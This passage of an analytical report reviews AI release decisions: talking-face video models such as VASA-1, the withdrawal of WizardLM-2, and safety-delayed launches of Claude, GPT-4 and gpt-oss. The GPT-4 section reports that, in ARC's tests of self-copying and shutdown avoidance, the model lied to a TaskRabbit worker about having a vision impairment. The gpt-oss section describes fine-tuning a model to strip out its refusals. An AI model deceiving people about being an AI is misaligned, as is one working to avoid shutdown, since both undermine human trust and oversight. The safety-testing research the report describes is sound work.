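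A year after EMO, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, extended the technique from faces to whole bodies. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 18,700 hours of video of people for *OmniHuman-1*, but only 13% of it showed lips and poses clearly enough to teach a model how speech relates to movement. Earlier teams had discarded the less clear footage in their own collections. Lin and colleagues used theirs to teach the model general human motion from text descriptions and still pictures, then added audio and later poses as training progressed. The model could generate video of people gesturing, singing and handling objects. VASA-1 could not, because it was limited to the head and the top of the torso.

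ByteDance published no weights with the paper, but it later offered OmniHuman through Dreamina, its image and video generation service. Both Chinese companies kept the weights and sold or gave away a hosted service, as Microsoft eventually did. VASA-1 is the clearer case of withholding for safety, because Microsoft tied any release to responsible use.

### Open models and the lag

People could already animate a portrait with open software when Microsoft announced VASA-1. SadTalker was a year old, and AniPortrait, which used diffusion, had appeared in March 2024. Better open models soon followed, including *Hallo* (June 2024), *EchoMimic* (July 2024) and *Hallo3* (December 2024).

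Nobody outside Microsoft could test VASA-1 against open models. The best available comparison is indirect, through SadTalker, which both Microsoft and ByteDance used as a baseline. Lin and colleagues ran SadTalker and several newer open models on the public collections CelebV-HQ, which has varied scenes, and RAVDESS, which has people speaking and singing indoors.

| Model | Lip match, CelebV-HQ | Lip match, RAVDESS | FVD, CelebV-HQ | FVD, RAVDESS |
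|---|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker | 3.84 | 4.30 | 171.8 | 22.5 |
| Hallo | 4.13 | 4.06 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| EchoMimic | 3.14 | 3.29 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Hallo3 | 3.93 | 4.45 | 42.1 | 26.0 |
| OmniHuman-1 (weights withheld) | 5.20 | 5.26 | 46.4 | 15.9 |

In Microsoft's test, VASA-1 had half SadTalker's FVD (lower is better) and a 45% higher lip-sync score. Hallo had less than a third of SadTalker's FVD on CelebV-HQ but did worse than SadTalker on RAVDESS, and its lip-sync scores were about the same as SadTalker's. Even Hallo3 improved lip sync very little. The tests used different clips, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that open models caught up with VASA-1's picture quality in some settings well before they caught up with its lip sync.

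The lag therefore depends on the use. Hallo was probably good enough for short recorded clips watched on a phone, so the lag there was about two months. Hallo3 came out eight months after VASA-1 and still did not match its lip accuracy, so uses that need that accuracy had a longer lag.

The most relevant open model for live impersonation is LivePortrait, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou released in July 2024, about three months after Microsoft announced VASA-1. It transfers the movements of one person's face to a photograph of another, so an impostor can perform on camera instead of supplying audio. Its developers reported a speed of 12.8 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 4090, the same card Microsoft had used.

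Copying VASA-1 did not require unusual resources either. Xu and colleagues trained its two main parts in about ten days, the larger one on a workstation with four graphics cards. When they trained the movement network on a tenth of the data, 50,000 short clips, its lip score did not fall, although the head moved less and the FVD rose to 147. They had also published the design. *JoyVASA* (2024), an open model released seven months later, also uses diffusion to generate facial and head movements from sound.

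A later release, *Hallo2* (2024), made longer videos at higher resolution. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), a test collection for deepfake detectors, lists the code of Hallo2 and Hallo3 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. It rates Hallo3's output as generally high quality, with subtler flaws than those of some other open models. As of 2026, anyone with suitable hardware can run these models without asking a company's permission or proving that the person in the photograph agreed.

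### How Microsoft released VASA-1

Microsoft's own release was gradual. On 29 September 2025 it introduced Copilot Portraits, animated faces for spoken conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reported, citing a post on Copilot's Discord server, that the feature ran on VASA-1. Users had almost no way to impersonate anyone with it. They could not upload a photograph and, according to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, chose from 40 faces that were deliberately not photorealistic. Microsoft opened the experiment to a limited number of adults in Canada, the UK and the US, and capped their time on it.

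Microsoft took the larger step on 20 November, 19 months after the original announcement. *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry* (DONGLI, 2025) announced a public preview of Photo Avatar, a VASA-1 product for developers. It included 30 ready-made faces, and customers could order a custom one made from a single image. The announcement did not mention the condition Microsoft had set in 2024 or explain how the company had met it.

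In practice, Microsoft relied on checks on its customers rather than on certainty. Microsoft's preview instructions, *What is custom text to speech avatar*, told customers to apply for access and, if the photograph showed a real person, to supply a video of that person reading a consent statement. Microsoft staff then set up the avatar manually. In June 2026 the company made custom avatars self-service, which cut setup time from weeks to hours, according to Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026).

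Microsoft still required the consent video in October 2026, when its *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* explained how to combine a custom face with a cloned voice. A forger could try to fake the consent video with an open model, but would have little reason to, since the same model could make the final fake.

### Real people in Sora and Seedance 2.0

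A developer can also release a model and hold back one feature. OpenAI did so with Sora, a general video generator that it previewed in February 2024 and released on 9 December. Sora could animate an uploaded photograph, but OpenAI let only a subset of users upload pictures or videos of people. The Associated Press's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) described that subset as a small group of invited testers. OpenAI's *Sora is here* said the company intended to extend the feature as its protections against deepfakes improved.

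OpenAI had some evidence for the limit. Outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos, and according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) their work showed that Sora needed stronger filters to stop people from turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI published accuracy figures for several filters, but not for the one against misuse of a person's likeness, which is the most relevant to uploaded faces. Its software caught 97.6% of attempts to make nude or suggestive videos, and 98.2% of deceptive election requests in a test of about 500 artificial examples.

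Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, began with similar restrictions. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* ruled out uploads of videos and of photorealistic pictures of people. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI later allowed photographs of family and friends if users declared that they had the person's consent. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly and watermarked them whenever users shared them. But such a declaration is a weak check, and Consumer Reports had criticised voice-cloning services for relying on it. OpenAI had closed Sora by 26 April 2026, according to a notice on its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

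ByteDance restricted its video generator, Seedance 2.0, after the public had begun using it. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) describes a model that generates picture and sound together. Open testing began in China on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday 9 February, Pan Tianhong, a popular technology presenter, posted a video of what the model had made from one photograph of him. It had imitated his voice, reconstructed his office and shown him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

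By Tuesday ByteDance had suspended the feature that generated a person's voice from a photo of their face, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Early testers also found they could no longer upload photos of real people. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) read the ban as a precaution and noted that the company had not explained it. A staff member at Jimeng, the ByteDance service that hosts the model, later told Chinese media that the limits were meant to keep the media environment healthy. By the official launch on Thursday, the service blocked celebrities' faces and made users verify their identity before generating videos of themselves.

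Pan had published many videos, so the model may have learned his face and voice together in training. His result therefore does not prove that a model can work out a stranger's voice from a face. If the model did learn them together, the danger would be greatest for people with a lot of footage online, and ByteDance's block on celebrities would cover only the best known of them.

ByteDance also paused Seedance 2.0's release outside China in March. Sources close to the company attributed the pause to copyright disputes, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

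### Fraud in video calls

The best-known fraud with fake faces predates all these models. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos.

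This account rests on the victim's report and the police investigation. Nobody has published a technical analysis of the footage, so outsiders cannot tell which software the fraudsters used or how good the faces were. If the police are right, the fraudsters needed only a convincing recording, rather than a model that works in real time, and an employee who would follow instructions without asking many questions.

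One large theft does not show how common the method is. The FBI sorts losses from AI-related fraud by type of scam, so its figures do not show how much money people lost to fake faces. The strongest reason for Microsoft's caution is that a live model such as VASA-1 would let a fraudster answer questions, which makes the trick harder to spot. But LivePortrait offered much of that ability by July 2024, and companies had to defend themselves whether or not Microsoft released anything. A simple defence against both recorded and live fakes is for the employee to call the chief financial officer back, on a number the company already has, before sending the money.

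## Microsoft's WizardLM-2

In April 2024, a Microsoft team in Beijing published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted them within hours. The team said it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. It did not say that anyone had found anything dangerous in the model. Other people had copied the weights before the team deleted them, and the copies were still online in 2026. Microsoft never re-released the model.

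### From launch to apology

The team announced WizardLM-2 on X at 15:47 UTC on Monday 15 April, just before midnight in Beijing (the time is encoded in the post's ID). The same announcement is still on Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page, with links to the weights in Microsoft's Hugging Face account and to a blog post about the model. The Internet Archive saved a copy of the blog post at 22:12 UTC.

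Nobody seems to have recorded exactly when the weights were removed. A user quoted on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page complained that they "were removed about 20 minutes ago", but the quote is undated. The team apologised on X at 05:10 UTC on 16 April, 13 hours and 23 minutes after the launch, so the weights were probably public for no longer than that. FavTutor said they were available for only a few hours.

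The team wrote that it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", toxicity testing. It had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well. It promised to finish the test quickly and re-release the model. Meanwhile, the old links led to error pages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was disappointed, and his company asked Microsoft for a solution, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

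### A model taught by other models

The team built WizardLM-2 by *fine-tuning* models that other companies had published, which means training them further. The largest version, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned copy of Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral had released the week before. It had 141 billion parameters but used only some of them for each token. The team also announced versions with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters.

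WizardLM-2 learned mostly from other AI models. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) described a method that they said had played a pivotal role in its success. The model being trained and several strong rivals answer the same instruction, and another language model scores each answer from 1 to 10. In one example, the instruction was to write five sentences ending in "apple". An answer that did so scored 10, while an answer with four sentences, only one of which ended in "apple", scored 3. Whenever the model in training loses, its developers train it to imitate the winner's answer. In later stages, they use pairs of winning and losing answers to train it to prefer the winning kind. The improved model then faces its rivals again.

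In the WizardLM-2 team's own tests, people who compared answers to difficult requests ranked the 8x22B version slightly behind GPT-4-1106-preview, then one of OpenAI's best models, and well ahead of an earlier GPT-4. They rated the smallest version about level with a model more than four times its size. The team chose the questions and ran the comparison, so these ratings are weak evidence. Users who tried the model that week had mixed reactions, according to AI News' *Lilian Weng on Video Diffusion* (2024), a machine-written digest of online discussions.

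### The missing test and the board

Toxicity testing measures how often a model produces text that is insulting, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit. Testers give the model prompts likely to provoke such text, and usually a second program scores the replies. It does not test for dangerous abilities, so a polite, accurate explanation of how to make a bomb might well pass.

A Microsoft employee told The Information that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication (quoted in Slashdot, *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, 2024). The employee said the board tested whether models could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

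Microsoft's (2023) policy document for the UK's AI Safety Summit described the board more narrowly, as a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed the most advanced models, including GPT-4, when they crossed capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on. The board's procedures dated from 2021. Microsoft separately reviewed models as they appeared in its products. A research team's fine-tuned copy of a Mistral model does not obviously fall under either review.

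In its apology, the team called the release process "new" and said that all new models "currently" had to pass the toxicity test, so Microsoft had probably extended its checks to research models not long before. That makes an honest oversight plausible, since the team had published about ten earlier models, the most recent around January 2024.

### OctoAI's test

Some people on Reddit assumed that Microsoft had removed the model because it was toxic, which made them want it more. OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for paying customers, had already added WizardLM-2 to its service. Within days it asked Vijil, a firm that sells AI evaluations, to test the 8x22B version for toxicity. They compared it with the Mixtral model it was built on and with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older Mistral model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

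Vijil took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and added others written by its own experts or by an AI model built to attack other models. It chose the most provocative prompts in each category and had an automatic toxicity detector judge the replies. OctoAI published the share of prompts on which each model passed:

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B, before fine-tuning | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
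|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 2,850 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 99.4% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 100% | 86.8% | 99.0% |
| Insults | 1,000 | 96.5% | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 96.4% | 79.6% | 96.4% |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 97.4% | 79.8% | 96.8% |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
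| Threats | 1,000 | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |

OctoAI gave WizardLM-2 an overall score of 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the original Mixtral 8x22B and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The first two scores are simple averages of the nine categories, but the third is a mistake. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's results average 98.49, slightly more than WizardLM-2's. Of the 9,900 individual prompts, WizardLM-2 failed 112, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct failed 136 and the original Mixtral 8x22B failed 949. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well as an ordinary chatbot of the time and much better than the model it came from. The original Mixtral 8x22B was a base model, like Galactica, so it tended to continue an offensive prompt with more offensive text.

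OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model, and Vijil was advertising its testing service. Fifty adversarial prompts are also very few for judging how well the model would resist a determined user. Microsoft has not published its own toxicity test or pass mark, so nobody outside the company can say whether WizardLM-2 would have passed. But the gap between 112 failures and 949 is too large to be explained by tester bias, and Mistral's original model, which was more toxic, was already free to download.

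### Copies, licences and hosts

The 8x22B version takes up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so a fast home connection of one gigabit per second can download it in roughly 40 minutes. Several people downloaded it before Microsoft deleted it and uploaded the files again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) found that the WizardLM channel on the chat service Discord also linked to a list of copies.

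The team had published the 8x22B and 7B versions under Apache 2.0, an irrevocable licence that lets anyone copy, alter, sell and redistribute the files. Microsoft could have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant such a licence without the board's approval. If it did, it did not succeed, because copies of the models stayed online under Microsoft's name.

According to LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B*, the 70B version had a different licence, Meta's Llama 2 Community licence, which also permits redistribution but with more conditions. There was probably nothing to redistribute, though, because Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, still listed the 70B version as "coming soon" about a year after the launch.

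Commercial hosts kept the model available to people without the hardware to run it. OctoAI offered it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to many hosts, added it on 16 April 2024, the day of the apology, and charged $0.65 per million tokens. In May 2026 it was still charging $0.62, and the model ranked 240th in weekly use. According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page, no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026. Much better open models had long been available by then, so lack of demand is a likelier cause than late action by Microsoft.

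The model's files are easier to find than a service that hosts it. The main copy, on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, was still online in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in a month. Ollama had counted 615,400 combined downloads of the 7B and 8x22B versions by April 2026, though such counts can include the same person several times.

### The release that never came

Microsoft has published no results from the promised toxicity test. In late 2024 the team's Hugging Face page listed ten of its older models but not WizardLM-2. In June 2026 the account that had posted the apology had no public models.

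In July 2024 the WizardLM team, still at Microsoft, published *Arena Learning* and a second paper on generating training data. The team trained a successor, WizardLM-β, by having it compete against other models, including the withdrawn 8x22B model, so Microsoft was still using WizardLM-2 after it stopped distributing it. In May 2025 Can Xu, a lead author of *Arena Learning*, announced that the team had left for the Chinese company Tencent.

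A forgotten test could well explain why Microsoft removed the model, but it is a poor explanation for why the company did not bring it back. Vijil ran 9,900 prompts within days, and Microsoft could have done the same. People proposed several other reasons, some on the first day.

Some Slashdot commenters suspected that the model had serious defects. OctoAI's results are evidence against a toxicity problem, though Microsoft may have run other tests and disliked what it found. Other commenters joked that the model knew too much about Chinese politics, or speculated that Microsoft feared offending Beijing. They offered no evidence, and the employee's account of the approval rule would explain the withdrawal without such a motive.

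A legal problem is more plausible. The day after the launch, AI News recorded an unconfirmed question about "legal concerns". WizardLM-2 was trained with the help of other companies' models, and some companies, including OpenAI, restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. But the team had not hidden its method. *WizardLM 2*, an article on the website of the software company Anakin, repeated the team's description of those models as "licensed" open and proprietary models. Three months later, a paper by Luo and colleagues that carried Microsoft's name listed GPT-4o and GPT-4-1106-preview among the rival models whose better answers were used to train WizardLM-β. A company worried about this practice would be unlikely to publicize it. The argument is not conclusive, because publishing a paper is different from distributing a model, and Microsoft did not release WizardLM-β's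 weights in place of WizardLM-2.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to leave the model offline. It sold access to GPT-4, and its researchers were giving away a model they rated almost as good. Nobody has produced a document or witness to show that this influenced the decision. The simplest explanation is that the team did forget the test, and that senior people at Microsoft then saw little to gain from approving a model that everyone who wanted it already had.

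### What a check before upload could have changed

Deleting the weights did very little to protect the public. Copies were already circulating by the time the team apologised, and news of the deletion attracted people who might otherwise have ignored the model. The deletion also left users worse off in one respect, because the team could no longer publish a corrected version or a warning where people would look for it. Users relied instead on copies uploaded by strangers, and the main copy reproduced the original description, which did not mention the missed test.

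Testing WizardLM-2 before the upload would have taken the team a few days. If the model had failed, they could have retrained it while they still had the only copy. Once the weights were public, the test result hardly mattered, which may be one reason Microsoft never announced it.

The team could make this mistake because Microsoft relied on researchers to remember its rule. The team released the weights through Microsoft's own Hugging Face account, so the company could have set that account to keep new models private until a reviewer approved them. This setting would stop a researcher who forgot a step from releasing a model, though an employee could still leak one deliberately.

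Microsoft has since tightened its procedures, although it has not publicly linked the changes to WizardLM-2. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal workflow tool for documenting pre-release reviews, and a review that covered every new model in Phi, the company's family of small language models. The company's current *Responsible AI Transparency Report* refers to a central process for verifying before release that teams have dealt with the risks. Neither description makes clear whether a researcher could still publish a model without approval.

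## Launches postponed for safety testing, 2022–2025

Anthropic and OpenAI postponed the release of three language models between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic kept its first Claude chatbot private in 2022, mainly to avoid starting a race between AI companies. OpenAI spent about half a year testing and retraining GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023, and in July 2025 it delayed an open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, to run more safety tests. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team, by contrast, published its model first and promised to test it afterwards. The three delayed models all eventually came out, so the value of each delay depends on what the company did with the time and what its rivals did meanwhile.

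### Claude, 2022 to March 2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It disclosed this in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, and added that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Perrigo's TIME profile *Inside Anthropic* places the decision in summer 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Anthropic had not promised a launch date, so only its later account supports calling this a postponement.

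Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He repeated this on a podcast in February 2026, saying the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. The company was more worried about how other companies would react to Claude than about what users might do with it, and no test of the model could have shown how those companies would react.

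Anthropic used the delay for testing. It gave selected outside researchers access from 2022, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes a closed trial lasting a few months with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. Claude launched publicly on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and was somewhat overshadowed by the excitement about OpenAI's model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*.

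By then the race had begun anyway, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after Anthropic's decision by Perrigo's reckoning. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a 2026 Daily Sabah report based partly on four people familiar with the matter, says OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant together with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the report, they heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as possible.

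If the four people are right, Claude sped up the race even though Anthropic had not released it. Anthropic's silence may have delayed the first popular chatbot from summer to November, but without the rumours the delay might have been up to three and a half months longer. Amodei's estimate that the world "probably" gained a few months is consistent with this, but it is a guess, because nobody knows how quickly OpenAI would have responded to a Claude launch in the summer.

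Perrigo estimated that the wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Daily Sabah reported that the company took about three years to catch up with OpenAI.

A 2023 CSET report discussed language model releases as *costly signals*, actions that make a stated intention believable because they are hard to fake. It argued that by waiting for somebody else to release a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Anthropic clearly gave up a chance to be first, but it probably did not expect to give up as much as it did. According to an account of ChatGPT's launch quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI's own employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.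 ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

Amodei told Perrigo he suspected waiting was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly, although both would do better if both cooperated. A company that waits alone loses customers to competitors that don't wait.

### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

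OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements. Like Anthropic, OpenAI delayed partly because it feared that racing between companies would lower safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect racing. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and its release of ChatGPT during the original delay sped up the race more than the delay slowed it.

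From August, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to *red-team* GPT-4, or deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm. They found, for example, that it could shorten research into unconventional weapons by several hours compared with a search engine, though its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI drew on their findings for some of the material it used to retrain the model.

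OpenAI retrained GPT-4 in two main ways. The first was training on human feedback, as with ChatGPT. Another model learned to predict how contractors would rank answers, and it scored GPT-4's attempts. This left gaps where the contractors' instructions were unclear, so OpenAI added a GPT-4 classifier that compared each answer with a written rubric and sorted it into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, and for answering harmless requests. To teach it to tell the two kinds of request apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar ones that asked for nothing forbidden.

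OpenAI illustrated the difference with pairs of answers. An early version outlined how to make a bomb, and a later one refused. The training also corrected some excessive caution. The early version refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, while the later one suggested duty-free shops and local tobacconists. In one pair from the system card, the launch version still failed. When a tester asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not take down, the early version suggested euphemisms, and the launch version wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI chose these pairs as examples, so they do not show how often each kind of answer occurred.

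OpenAI also published overall figures:

| Measure | GPT-4 at launch, compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less often |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical ones, according to OpenAI's policy | 29% more often |
| Toxic continuations of RealToxicityPrompts | 0.73%, against 6.48% |
| Avoiding invented facts, on OpenAI's internal tests | 19 percentage points better |

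An 82% reduction means that if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered nine. These are large improvements, but GPT-3.5 was an older and weaker model, so the figures combine the effect of the safety work with that of every other change between the two models. They do not show how much safer GPT-4 became between August and March.

OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested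 were ineffective at spreading on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model and never tested the final version, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both. The final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

According to GeekWire, Microsoft confirmed on the day GPT-4 launched that the public preview of its new Bing search engine had run on an early version of the model for the previous five weeks, since about 7 February. OpenAI's six months of preparation therefore overlapped with a public trial at another company. Bing sometimes argued with users, and Microsoft had to adjust it. Microsoft did not say which of OpenAI's protections the early version had, so Bing's behaviour doesn't show what the last five weeks of OpenAI's work achieved.

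### Two delays to gpt-oss, June and July 2025

OpenAI announced on 31 March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model, its first since GPT-2, according to ActuIA. It then postponed the launch twice, for different reasons. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that Altman said in June the company needed more time because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". He gave no safety reason, and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted in July that he had never explained the remark.

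The second delay came on Friday 11 July, a few days before the new launch date. This time Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Clark meant that OpenAI could not retire the model once people had downloaded it.

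In the same week, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2, a strong rival whose weights anyone could download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* mentioned it among OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI launched gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Fortune). The safety delay had lasted about three weeks.

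### Training the model to be dangerous

The usual test of an open-weight model is to send it harmful requests and count the refusals. This measures the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI therefore attacked its own model before releasing it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as a skilled team might if it could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

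The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% without making it less capable, so OpenAI's refusal training offered little protection against anyone able to repeat the procedure.

For biology, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web and answer expert questions. They also trained it to find mistakes that o3, a strong model available only through OpenAI's own services, had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and they blocked websites containing the solutions.

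The comparison models were o3 and three open-weight models: Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below the High level in its Preparedness Framework, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
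|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

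The fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat the human experts' score on the long answers but scored below them at finding errors in procedures. On four further tests, which the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio helped to run, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The study's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore a little too strong for biology, although matching o3 would still put it below High.

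The hacking results were weaker. Fine-tuning made little difference to scores on professional-level challenges, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management or clumsy use of tools, which more hacking training did not fix. The team estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would attract notice on a live system.

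OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This testing produced much better evidence than most developers in earlier cases published, because it examined the danger that open weights create, but it could still have underestimated the worst case. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools were basic. The team did not try giving the model the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work.

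The comparison with the other open-weight models has a different weakness, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm and so underestimated how dangerous they could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse beside them than it probably was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little to the existing risk. But if many companies reason this way and each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can seem acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem and recommended judging absolute risk as well.

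Some of this work was done before the July delay. The team had consulted sources for its hacking challenges by 16 May, so the study was probably under way two months earlier. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out, so they do not include it. OpenAI's own comparison with Kimi K2 must have come later, probably during the extra weeks. Kimi K2 also raised the baseline for comparison, so releasing gpt-oss in August added less risk than releasing it in early July would have, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

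### Reports of shorter testing

Three months before the July delay, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that some testers got less than a week for the most powerful new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". When a journalist later asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, though a framework that requires the right tests may still not give testers enough time to do them well.

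GPT-4's six months included retraining as well as testing, and the testers mostly worked on early versions. OpenAI tested the launch version four days before release, and ARC never saw it. A fair comparison would count only the time testers had with the final version, or one very close to it, and by that measure GPT-4 may not have been tested for much longer than the models of 2025.

Software can now run in hours many tests that took people weeks, so shorter testing is not always worse. But red-teamers still need time to learn how a model behaves, and fine-tuning a model for the worst case requires expert data and long training runs. The gpt-oss study shows that OpenAI could still do such slow work in 2025, for a model it could never recall. Slow testing matters most for such models, but this is little evidence of how much time OpenAI gave testers for its other models.

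### Evidence that a delay worked

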